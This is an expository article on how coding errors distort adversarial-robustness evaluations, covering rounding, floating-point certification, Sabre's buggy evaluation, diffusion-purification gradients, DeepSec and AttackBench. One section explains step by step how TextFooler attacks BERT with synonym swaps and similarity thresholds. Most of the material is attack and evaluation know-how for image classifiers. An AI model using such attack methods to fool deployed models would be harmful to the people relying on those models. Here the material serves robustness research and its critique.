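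The 10% is the result for someone who runs the tool with default settings and saves the output. It doesn't contradict the rates Carlini and Wagner published, because those already included rounding. Bu and colleagues caution that their tests don't rank the tools fairly, since they kept each tool's own model and settings where they could.

Rounding most affects attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, because they stop just past the point where the model's answer changes, and rounding easily pushes the image back. FGSM uses the whole bound, and its success rate on MNIST fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%. The success rate of the early iterative attack that moves in steps of one brightness level did not fall. But code wrapped around an attack can reintroduce the problem. Foolbox, an attack library, by default followed this attack with a search between the original and adversarial images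 for a closer example, which can end on fractional values.

Rounding can also move an example across the bound. A bound of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, so a change at the limit may round up to 77. When Bu and colleagues set the bound for FGSM to 76/255 instead, the small loss from rounding also disappeared. A bound of 8/255 is safe if the original has whole-number values, because both ends of the allowed range are then whole numbers and rounding can't cross them. But if the program resized the original after loading it, the original may have fractional values. A value of 100.6 may then rise to 108.6 and round to 109, a change of 8.4 levels.

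Lossy formats such as JPEG cause larger changes, because they discard fine detail and can shift pixel values by several levels. Compression may erase the perturbation or add to it. If someone compares a JPEG of the attacked image with an uncompressed original, the difference includes the compression error and may exceed 8/255 even though the attack obeyed the bound. PNG avoids compression error, but saving to an ordinary 8-bit PNG still rounds pixel values.

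Whether an unrounded image counts as valid depends on the threat model. The definition by Croce and Hein accepts any value between 0 and 1, so an example that fails after rounding still counts as a success under their rules, though it would fail against a service that accepts only image files. An evaluation that claims to model an attack on such a service but tests unrounded images has an error.

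### Why a correct example can exceed the bound

Even correct code can return a perturbation slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, because computers round most fractions to floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. When a program adds $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 to a pixel value in that range, the result can be off by up to half that distance, about a millionth of $\varepsilon$. FGSM changes nearly all of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by the full $\varepsilon$, so at least one change will very likely exceed $\varepsilon$ slightly.

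Because of rounding error, a strict test of whether the norm is at most $\varepsilon$ can reject a correct example, so the comparison needs a tolerance. On the 0-to-1 scale with 32-bit numbers, 0.000001 works well. It is more than thirty times the largest rounding error and nearly 4,000 times smaller than one brightness level, which is too small to hide an error of scale. The tolerance has to suit the number format and the scale. With 16-bit numbers, which programmers use to save memory, the rounding error can reach 0.00024. On the 0-to-255 scale, 32-bit errors can reach about 0.000008. Whole-number images need no tolerance, because the program can subtract and compare them exactly.

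A tolerance is harmless when the result is a percentage of successful attacks, but certification claims that no adversarial example exists within a computed radius, and a single exception refutes it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for such exceptions. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the exact radius in ordinary (Euclidean) distance is

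$$R = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

Rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. One attack exploits this by moving the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then trying many neighbouring floating-point values. When perturbations were measured with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the attack succeeded against over 50% of random linear classifiers and in up to 15% of attempts on a neural network. The success rates fell but stayed above zero when the test used a guaranteed upper limit on each perturbation's true size, which ruled out underestimated norms as the explanation.

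Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius is not safe in general, because the error grows with the number of input values and operations. In some cases, their attack still succeeded after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They propose using interval arithmetic instead, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, and certifying only the lower limit of the radius.

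### An angle without its π

Text has no equivalent of a brightness level that can be changed imperceptibly, since replacing even one word is visible. An attack on a text classifier therefore needs other limits, usually that the new text keeps the original's meaning and grammar. Programs enforce these limits with numerical scores.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is a well-known example. One of its targets was BERT, a language model that was then among the strongest at classifying text. The attack works in four steps:

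1. It deletes each word in turn to see which deletions most reduce the model's confidence in its original answer.
2. For the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 likely synonyms. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures similarity. The paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.7.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a second model, which turns whole passages into vectors.
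4. It makes the best remaining replacement and moves on to the next word until the classifier's answer changes.

The sentence check contained a coding error, which the developers of TextAttack, a library that reimplements published text attacks, describe in a comment in their source code. The check was supposed to use angular similarity. If $\theta$ is the angle between two sentence vectors in radians, this is

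$$s = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

so identical directions score 1 and opposite directions 0. TextFooler's code left out the division by $\pi$ and computed $1 - \theta$. Its threshold was 0.5. With the correct formula, the check would accept any angle up to $\pi/2$, or 90°. With the faulty one, it accepted angles only up to 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. To reproduce that behaviour with the correct formula, TextAttack's developers had to raise the threshold:

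$$1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} \approx 0.841$$

The bug rejected replacements that the intended rule would have allowed, so on its own it could only weaken the attack and make the target models look more robust. Correcting the formula without changing the threshold would allow sentences that are much more distorted.

TextAttack's developers found that the code also set the minimum cosine for words at 0.5 instead of the published 0.7, which widens the allowed angle from about 46° to 60°. TextAttack's version compares each new text with the previous one, not with the original. The pseudocode by Jin, Jin and colleagues does the same when it filters candidates, although their description refers to the source text. Small changes in meaning can therefore add up, as the pixel changes did in the staged attack. Four changes of 28.6° in the same direction would come to about 115°.

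TextAttack's settings for TextFooler skip the sentence check for short texts. The check uses a window of 15 words, and any shorter text receives a score of 1, as the code in TextAttack's *sentence encoder* shows. SNLI and MultiNLI, two sets of sentence pairs that Jin, Jin and colleagues used, have average lengths of 8 and 11 words. If the program counts only the sentence under attack, it would have skipped the check for most of these pairs.

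### When the limit itself is too loose

An attack can implement its similarity limit correctly and still change the meaning of a text. A user on GitHub pointed to a TextFooler example in which "imaginable" replaced "unthinkable" in a film review. The two words are antonyms, but their vectors are similar enough to pass the check. The reported accuracy under attack therefore counted the altered review as a model error, although a reader would agree that its meaning had changed. Comparing the code with the paper would not fix this, because the similarity score is a poor measure of meaning.

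Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how common such failures were. They tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an earlier attack that also swaps synonyms, drawing 100 successful examples at random for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten paid judges per example rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

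They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people were satisfied. Judges rated word pairs and altered passages at various levels of similarity, which led to a minimum cosine of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the latter with a different sentence model. The new version, TFAdjusted, also rejects any replacement that introduces an error according to the grammar checker. The search procedure stayed the same. Morris and colleagues ran both versions against BERT on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and MR) and the two sets of sentence pairs:

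| Dataset | Success with original limits | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, so Yelp still fell just short of the target. The grammar result is less informative because the checker that scored the examples had also filtered them, so zero errors was the only possible outcome.

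The stricter limits cut the success rates by 84% to 94% of their original values, but this doesn't prove that the same share of TextFooler's successes was invalid. A threshold that satisfies judges on average also rejects some replacements that preserve the meaning, and a better search might find examples that TFAdjusted missed. BERT may therefore be more vulnerable than the success rates under the stricter limits suggest. Still, the original rates overstate its vulnerability, since judges were on average unsure whether the original attack preserved meaning.

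The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the drop in success. When Morris and colleagues removed it from TFAdjusted, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence limit raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 5.8%. TextFooler's code also applied the word limit more loosely than its paper described. But the comparison goes from the original settings straight to a word limit of 0.9, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fixing that discrepancy and how much from tightening a published limit that was itself too loose.

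Loose limits can also make a new attack look better than an old one. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but it used both a different search and weaker limits. When Morris and colleagues gave the two searches the same limits on the MR dataset, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under stricter limits. The advantage of TextFooler's search was speed, since GeneticAttack's needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

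## How can a coding error make a weak defence look strong?

A coding error that weakens an attack's search makes the attack find fewer adversarial examples, so more inputs survive and the defence looks stronger than it is. Measuring the perturbations won't reveal this kind of error, because it doesn't make them oversized.

A coding error made the defence Sabre look strong enough to be accepted for 2024 by a leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre transforms each input to remove adversarial noise and passes the result to a classifier. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the designers' own evaluation code. The designers responded with new code, which had new faults. Carlini had broken four versions by the time he revised his paper on 1 July 2024.

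### Two impossible results

A reader could spot problems in the Sabre paper without opening the code. Sabre's designers reported 92.66% accuracy on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, under perturbations of up to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. With that bound an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, as the staged attack could after 16 stages, so no classifier can score much above 10% (11% if it always answers "1", the most common digit in the test set). Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* gives the claimed accuracy at this bound as over 60%, which is also impossible.

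The second sign came from a test on recordings of spoken commands. Sabre classified 83.57% of them correctly without an attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. But an attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered inputs. The designers replied that their defence removes noise from its inputs and so becomes more accurate. Carlini answered that a program that returns every input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used. Even if the designers are right about the source of the extra accuracy, their evaluation still lacked a working attack.

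Reviewers had missed errors of this kind before. In 2023, the same conference accepted a defence whose designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a perturbation bound of 2.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 would already let an attacker replace any image with any other. The designers also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an MNIST image would fail, although nearly all the digits lie entirely inside that area.

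Impossible numbers prove that an evaluation has an error, but they don't show where it is. For Sabre, Carlini found the cause in the code that computes gradients.

### A wrapper in the wrong place

Sabre's evaluation code used BPDA, which substitutes a simpler function's gradient where a component has no usable one. Sabre's transformation had a usable gradient, but the code discarded it.

The code put the transformation inside a "BPDA wrapper" without naming a replacement function, which normally means that the wrapper uses the identity. Write $z = T(x)$ for the transformed input and $J$ for the matrix that holds the derivative of every value of $z$ with respect to every value of $x$. The chain rule gives the correct gradient on the left, and the wrapper passes back the one on the right:

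$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_z L \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \nabla_x L \approx \nabla_z L$$

The two are close if the transformation barely changes its input. Otherwise the attack can go badly wrong. Suppose a filter, simpler than Sabre's, replaces each of two neighbouring values with their average. The loss rises by 3 for every unit added to the first filtered value and falls by 1 for every unit added to the second. Raising both inputs by $\varepsilon$ raises both averages by $\varepsilon$, so the loss goes up by $3\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$. The wrapper leaves the averaging out of the gradient, so the attack raises the first input by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$. Their average stays the same, and so does the loss.

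Carlini deleted the wrapper, changing only one line of the designers' own attack. The attack could then follow the gradient through the transformation, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Because he changed nothing else, a looser perturbation bound or a different threat model couldn't explain the result.

The wrapper may also have made the evaluation look more careful than it was. BPDA is a standard part of adaptive attacks, so a reviewer checking for an adaptive attack might be reassured to see it.

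### Rounding with a backwards slope

The designers told Carlini that their first code release was incomplete. Their new version rounded the input values, a step the paper had not described.

The blog post shows the line of code that sets the rounding precision based on the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$. The code rounds to one decimal place for small values of $\varepsilon$ and to whole numbers once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.08. For MNIST's usual bound of 0.3, every pixel therefore becomes roughly 0 or 1. This gives some real protection, because an attacker can push a pixel across the threshold of 0.5 only if its original value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white.

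Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it has none. The designers used a "differentiable" version, which adds a slight slope to each flat stretch. In their code the slope is $-c$ for a coefficient $c$. A function with this property is

$$r(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) - c\,\big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)$$

The slope points the wrong way. Take a pixel of 0.40, a bound of 0.3 and a $c$ of 0.1 (an assumed value), and suppose the loss rises with the rounded output:

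| Pixel value | Ordinary rounding | Rounding with the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 (original) | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.03 |

The attacker should raise the pixel to 0.70, which increases the output by 1.07. But the gradient at 0.40 is −0.1, so a small increase in the pixel lowers the output. PGD follows the gradient and lowers the pixel to 0.10, which increases the output by only 0.03. Even if $c$ were tiny, PGD would move this pixel, and all the others, in the wrong direction, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

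Carlini had repaired the first version by removing a wrapper. He repaired the second by adding a BPDA wrapper around the rounding function, so that the attack treated it as the identity. Robust accuracy then fell, in his words, "below baseline levels". For an attack that uses only signs, reversing the step would have had the same effect, because the negative slope flips every sign.

### Why ignoring the rounding works

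The third version of the code rounded inputs to eight levels and had a gradient of zero. This time Carlini commented out one line while the attack was running, so that the gradient no longer passed through the rounding. Robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

It may seem odd that an attack can ignore rounding and still fool a model that rounds. If the eight levels are evenly spaced from black to white, neighbouring levels are 255/7, or about 36, brightness steps apart. A change of 8 is too small to move most values to another level. But a value that does cross a threshold moves by the full 36. For pixel values spread evenly between thresholds, a change of $\delta$ crosses one with probability $\delta/s$, where $s$ is the spacing, so the average change after rounding is

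$$\frac{\delta}{s} \cdot s = \delta$$

In a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 8 would move about 680 of the 3,072 values (22%) to a neighbouring level. Together, these changes add up to about as much as the whole perturbation before rounding, and for most purposes the identity approximates their total well. The argument fails for MNIST, whose pixels cluster at the two ends of the scale. It also fails for a filter like the one in the averaging example, which cancels some perturbations completely and preserves others. The identity was therefore a good replacement for Sabre's rounding but a poor one for its transformation.

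The fourth version became more accurate under attack, as the original had on spoken commands. Carlini broke the defence by reversing the direction of the attack's step. To a first approximation, a small step $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta \cdot \nabla L$, so if a step reliably lowers the loss, the opposite step should raise it. An attacker can therefore correct a consistently wrong gradient by flipping its sign, which would not help if the gradient were zero.

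### What Sabre's designers replied

The designers also argued that the public code was an out-of-date version of their method. They told Carlini that the paper omitted the rounding because space was short and the rounding was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence withstands attack only with the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't need the rounding, the attack on the original version stands.

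After the second attack, the designers said that their code needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini writes that he emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description of the change, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, also without success. He published on 6 May 2024. The designers sent him the third version about three weeks later, with about 300 lines of changes.

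Carlini is the source for both the attacks and the designers' replies, so the designers' position is reported here by their critic. He grants that research code may have bugs, particularly after someone has tidied it for release, but he objects that each repair changed the defence itself. Even a flawless evaluation of the second or third version could not have confirmed the numbers in the paper, because they came from a different defence.

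### Gradients through a hundred steps

Sabre's first bug was one misplaced wrapper. In defences that clean images with a diffusion model, the gradient is hard enough to compute that several research groups got it wrong. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an input, meant to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the image is classified. DiffPure, a prominent example, takes 100 steps to clean a CIFAR-10 image.

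To attack DiffPure with an exact gradient, a program has to work backwards through all 100 steps. If $x_k$ is the image with $k$ steps to go and $J_k$ holds the derivatives of $x_{k-1}$ with respect to $x_k$, the gradient of the loss passes from one step to the next as

$$\nabla_{x_k} L = J_k^\top \, \nabla_{x_{k-1}} L$$

Standard software keeps the internal calculations of every step until it needs them for this, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a related defence, describes three ways around the problem:

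- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, computes an approximate gradient without storing the steps.
- The surrogate method of Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, takes the gradient of a shorter process with fewer, larger steps.
- Checkpointing stores only the intermediate images. On the way back, the program repeats each step from its stored image to recover the missing calculations. It needs more time but should give the exact gradient.

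Checkpointing is exact only if the repeated step is identical to the original. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined existing attacks and found several ways in which the two steps differed.

One coding error affects the time value passed to the diffusion model at each call, which falls from 0.1 to 0 in steps of 0.001. A widely used library converts the starting time to its own number format before subtracting the steps. If the checkpointing code uses ordinary Python numbers instead, its times differ from the library's by tiny rounding errors, and the differences add up. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient error was more than 90% as long as the correct gradient once the process had about 30 steps, and reached 100% at the full 100 steps that DiffPure uses.

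Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one. The measured relative error doesn't establish this, because a gradient of all zeros would also have a relative error of 100%. Either gradient would be useless to an attacker. It is less clear which published results the clock error affected, since they write only that earlier programs "likely" relied on this library.

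Small differences between the two passes don't always matter. When the only remaining difference came from the graphics card's choice of calculation routines, the relative error was 0.007%.

A second fault affects guided purification, in which the defence compares the image with the original input at every step and pulls it back towards that input. The input then influences the result along many paths, once as the starting image and again through the guidance at each step. The gradient is the sum over all of them:

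$$\nabla_x L = g_{\text{start}} + \sum_{k} g_{\text{guide},k}$$

Basic checkpointing computes only the first term, the effect through the starting image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising a pixel value increases the loss by 0.2 through the starting image and decreases it by 0.05 through the guidance at each of 36 steps. The total effect is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, so an attacker should lower the pixel value. The incomplete gradient is +0.2, so the attack raises the pixel value instead.

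Adding the missing paths takes some care, because the guidance is often itself the gradient of the distance between two images. Differentiating it requires second derivatives, and standard software discards the information needed to compute them unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Otherwise, the program runs without an error message but returns an incomplete gradient. In a test on GDMP, a guided defence, the error from the missing paths was much larger than the correct gradient.

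The third fault was in the code for DiffHammer, an attack by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024). According to Kassis and colleagues, the code used a faulty form of the surrogate method. A correct surrogate uses the same large steps to clean the image and to compute gradients. DiffHammer's code cleaned the image in steps of 0.01 but computed gradients for steps of 0.02 from the images it had stored along the way, so the gradients were for a process it had never run.

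### How much the corrected gradients changed

Kassis and colleagues wrote their own checkpointing module and verified that every repeated step matched the original. They then reran earlier evaluations on 256 CIFAR-10 images at the usual bound of 8/255. Because purification is random, the result also depends on how many cleaned copies of each adversarial image the evaluator classifies. In the table, an image counts as broken if the classifier gets any of its copies wrong. The earlier figures come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and the DiffHammer paper.

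| Defence | Copies classified | Robust accuracy, earlier code | Robust accuracy, new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1, after the attack | 62.11% (Liu and colleagues) | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | 20, after the attack | 56.25% (Liu and colleagues) | 30.86% |
| GDMP | 20, after the attack | 40.97% (Liu and colleagues) | 10.55% |
| DiffPure | 10, at every attack step | 22.66% (DiffHammer) | 10.16% |
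| GDMP | 10, at every attack step | 27.54% (DiffHammer) | 7.81% |

The two DiffHammer rows come closest to isolating the effect of the gradient, because the attack method and the way of counting stayed the same. Robust accuracy fell by 12.5 points for DiffPure and almost 20 for GDMP. With 256 images, each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

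Liu and colleagues set out to fix unreliable evaluations and used checkpointing to get exact gradients, but they measured 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure. A year earlier, Lee and Kim had already brought it down to 48.28% with approximate gradients. If an exact gradient gives a weaker attack than an approximation, something is probably wrong with the code or the settings. Kassis and colleagues blame the code, but the two attacks also used different settings, so the comparison can't prove it.

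Faulty gradients also affected the ranking of attacks. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that standard attacks fail because averaging gradients over a defence's random choices (EoT) mixes useful gradients with misleading ones. In their experiments, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for a standard attack. Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct gradients and labelled each image by majority vote over ten purified copies. DiffHammer then led by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure. On GDMP the standard attack did better, reducing robust accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 25.39% for DiffHammer.

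Kassis and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that DiffHammer's refinements are unnecessary. When a single wrong copy counted as a success, DiffHammer still had the advantage on DiffPure with correct gradients, at 10.16% against 17.19%. They treat differences of this kind as noise, but a gap of 18 images is rather large for that.

The largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion. This defence generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so if a program leaves out the guidance paths, no gradient with respect to the input remains. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% after restoring the guidance paths.

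Part of that fall comes from stricter counting. The new figure counts an image as broken if any of 128 copies fails, whereas earlier evaluations typically classified a single copy. A majority vote over the 128 copies is a fairer comparison and usually helps the defence. Robust accuracy under that rule was 25.78%, so stricter counting can't account for most of the drop. The new attack also averaged its gradients over 128 random draws, up from the 10 to 20 that were common before, which would have strengthened it even without the bug fix.

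### A detector that received the answer

An evaluation can also overstate a defence's strength when there is nothing wrong with the defence's gradients. Some defences are detectors, which try to recognise adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. A detector's test data contains both unaltered and adversarial inputs, and the code must not reveal to the detector which is which.

In a GitHub issue titled *the target of the bim attack in the code?*, users describe a leak in the code for a detector called DBA. The detector attacks every input with BIM, an early relative of PGD, to push it towards a chosen class. According to these users, the code pushed unaltered inputs towards class 0 and adversarial ones towards class 1. The detector could then score well by identifying which class an input had been pushed towards, even if it had learned nothing about adversarial examples.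 In real use nobody would know which class to choose, because they wouldn't yet know whether the input was adversarial.

One user corrected the code and got results that differed from the published ones. Another, working from the paper's description, got very different numbers. Neither user gives figures in the discussion, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mistake is easy to make if a program stores whether an input is adversarial as a label of 1 or 0 and passes that label to an attack function that expects a target class.

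### Where a bug ends and gradient masking begins

The term "gradient masking" covers faults in a defence's code as well as in its design, but the two need different repairs. If the program doesn't compute the true gradient of the model under evaluation, the evaluation has a bug, and a correct gradient can be computed. If the gradient is exact and the attack still can't use it, the defence masks gradients by design.

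By this standard, only the first version of Sabre had a gradient bug. In the second and third versions, the software correctly computed the derivative of the rounding function, which was negative in the second and zero in the third. Those derivatives don't help an attacker, who has to replace the function with a smoother one and hope that it is close enough. The clock error and the missing guidance paths in the diffusion attacks were also bugs, and Kassis and colleagues could fix them without approximating anything.

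Researchers can easily mistake an error in the attack code for a property of the defence. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) blamed AutoAttack's failure against diffusion-based purification on properties of the defence, namely vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness, and designed a special attack to cope with them. Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% for AutoAttack with the adjoint method. But when Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with exact gradients, it reduced robust accuracy to 48.05%, nearly matching the special attack. Most of AutoAttack's earlier failure therefore came from the way researchers had computed the defence's gradient.

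DiffPure's randomness still gave some protection. Even when the attack used correct gradients, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with a majority vote over ten copies and 47.72% with 128. Those figures come from one family of attacks. Kassis and colleagues reduced the second to 3.13% with another attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. That attack limits perturbations by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so its success doesn't refute a claim of robustness within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. It is still unknown how much of the 47.72% would survive a better attack within that bound.

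The line between a bug and gradient masking is least clear for Sabre's rounding function. Its designers called it differentiable and presumably added the slope so that gradients could pass through, which would make the minus sign a mistake. But the function was part of the defence they released, and its exact gradient misled the attack. Either way, Carlini's repair changed the attack but not the rounded image or the classifier's output for it.

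## How reliable are shared attack libraries?

The errors in Sabre's evaluation code affected one defence. Many researchers call attacks from a shared library instead of writing their own, so an error in the library can affect every paper that relies on it. Library maintainers often rewrite published attacks to fit a common interface, and each rewrite can introduce mistakes.

### DeepSec's weak attacks

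An early case is DeepSec, a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues presented in 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the conference that later accepted Sabre. They tested 16 attacks against 13 defences, using their own versions of published methods. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, found that several of the attacks succeeded far less often than they should have. The table shows the success rates on MNIST:

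| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | New implementation, same model |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 76% | 95% | Official code in the CleverHans library |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published result |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published result |

JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, and a γ of 0.1 lets it change at most a tenth of the image's pixels. The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both programs attacked the same model. The 100% figure for BIM and PGD comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used other networks. Still, it would be surprising if an undefended network withstood PGD on one digit in six at such a large bound.

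Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. His own 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance can't explain the gap.

The spread is itself suspicious. FGSM has no random step, so the same model and images should give the same result every time. If each run drew a new sample of 1,000 images, the standard deviation would be only about 1.5 points:

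$$\sqrt{\frac{0.327 \times 0.673}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

A spread of 6.8 points would require samples of only about 48 images. Either the runs used very few images or some random factor affected many images at once.

With so much variation, one run per attack isn't enough to rank the attacks. DeepSec reports that PGD beat BIM by 6.8 points, but gives no error bars. If both vary as much as FGSM did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 6.8 \approx 9.6$ points, so a 6.8-point gap is weak evidence that PGD was stronger.

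### Comparing two implementations on the same weights

An unfinished draft of the critique shows how Carlini established that the low FGSM result came from a weak attack and not from a robust model. DeepSec's models ran in PyTorch and CleverHans only supported TensorFlow, a different machine learning framework, so he had to move the model first:

1. He loaded the trained weights of DeepSec's model into a TensorFlow copy.
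2. He ran both models on every training and test image and confirmed that their predictions and confidences agreed.
3. He attacked the copy with the FGSM code in CleverHans.
4. He saved the adversarial examples and ran DeepSec's original model on them, which gave the same success rate as on the copy.

Comparing confidences is a stricter test than comparing only predictions, since a slightly wrong copy could predict the same classes but have different gradients. The last step, checking the saved examples on the original model, matters most because examples that obey the perturbation bound and fool that model are valid even if the copy was wrong. DeepSec's FGSM code had therefore missed adversarial examples that another program could find with the same formula.

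The method shows that a fault exists but not where it is. At the time of the draft, Carlini couldn't explain what was wrong with DeepSec's code. For FGSM, a natural next step is to compare the two programs' outputs pixel by pixel, because according to the formula both should move a pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction wherever the gradient is clearly nonzero. PGD with random starting points allows such an exact comparison only if both programs use the same starting points.

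Agreement between two libraries is weaker evidence than disagreement. If one maintainer copied the attack from the other, both versions may contain the same bug.

### Which images count

DeepSec's comparison of defences would have been flawed even with correct attack code, because DeepSec created adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested each defended model on them. This measures whether examples transfer between models. An attacker with full access would instead use the defended model's own gradients.

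They also replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, so each attack had its own set of test images. Carlini shows the effect with two related attacks on CIFAR-10. LLC takes one step towards the class that the model considers least likely, and ILLC repeats smaller steps towards it. The target was a network that DeepSec's designers had trained on PGD examples:

| Attack | Examples replayed | Reported success | Images fooled |
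|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 39% | about 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

LLC appears more than twice as strong as ILLC by the reported percentages, but the calculation excluded the 866 of 1,000 images on which LLC had failed against the undefended model. ILLC had succeeded on all 1,000, so its percentage included the difficult images. If none of the 866 excluded examples would have fooled the defended model, LLC's success rate over all 1,000 images is about 5%. The true rate could be higher because nobody tested those examples, but examples that fail on an undefended network seem unlikely to do well against a defended one.

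Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the images before they run any attack and keeping all of them in the denominator, including those on which the attack crashes or returns nothing.

DeepSec then ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. If a defence keeps 90% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth, its average is 81%, although any attacker would choose the tenth. Adding a weak attack raises the average, and so does a bug that weakens an existing attack. The average also mixed perturbations measured by three norms, so it didn't describe any single threat model.

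The defence trained on PGD examples had a further problem. Mądry and colleagues had trained a large network only on adversarial examples, with 83 passes through the MNIST training data. DeepSec mixed in unaltered images, used a smaller network and stopped after 20 passes. DeepSec concluded that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better, contradicting earlier results. Carlini thinks these differences in training may explain the contradiction.

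He examined four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each. He advises comparing every rewritten attack with existing code, as DeepSec could have done with CleverHans.

### A benchmark for attack code

DeepSec is a single platform, so it can't show how common such problems are. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It took code from six libraries (AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and Torchattacks) and, where possible, from the researchers who invented each attack. It tested all 102 against five CIFAR-10 models, then tested a smaller selection against four ImageNet models, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

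Each attack could use at most 2,000 model passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. A PGD step needs one of each, so the budget allows about 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of steps instead would favour attacks that use many passes per step.

Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit without editing the attacks by putting the model in a wrapper that counts the passes. When the budget for an image runs out, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can't make any more progress. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example the attack has tried, because some programs return their last candidate instead. Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings, except that they shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the budget.

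Some attacks, such as PGD, search within a fixed bound, while others look for the smallest perturbation that works. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest bound at which each fixed-bound attack succeeded. They ran the attack repeatedly, doubling $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrowed the range. These runs shared the budget of 2,000 passes.

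### The optimality score

For every attack $a$ and bound $\varepsilon$, let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the measured robust accuracy. A stronger attack makes this curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

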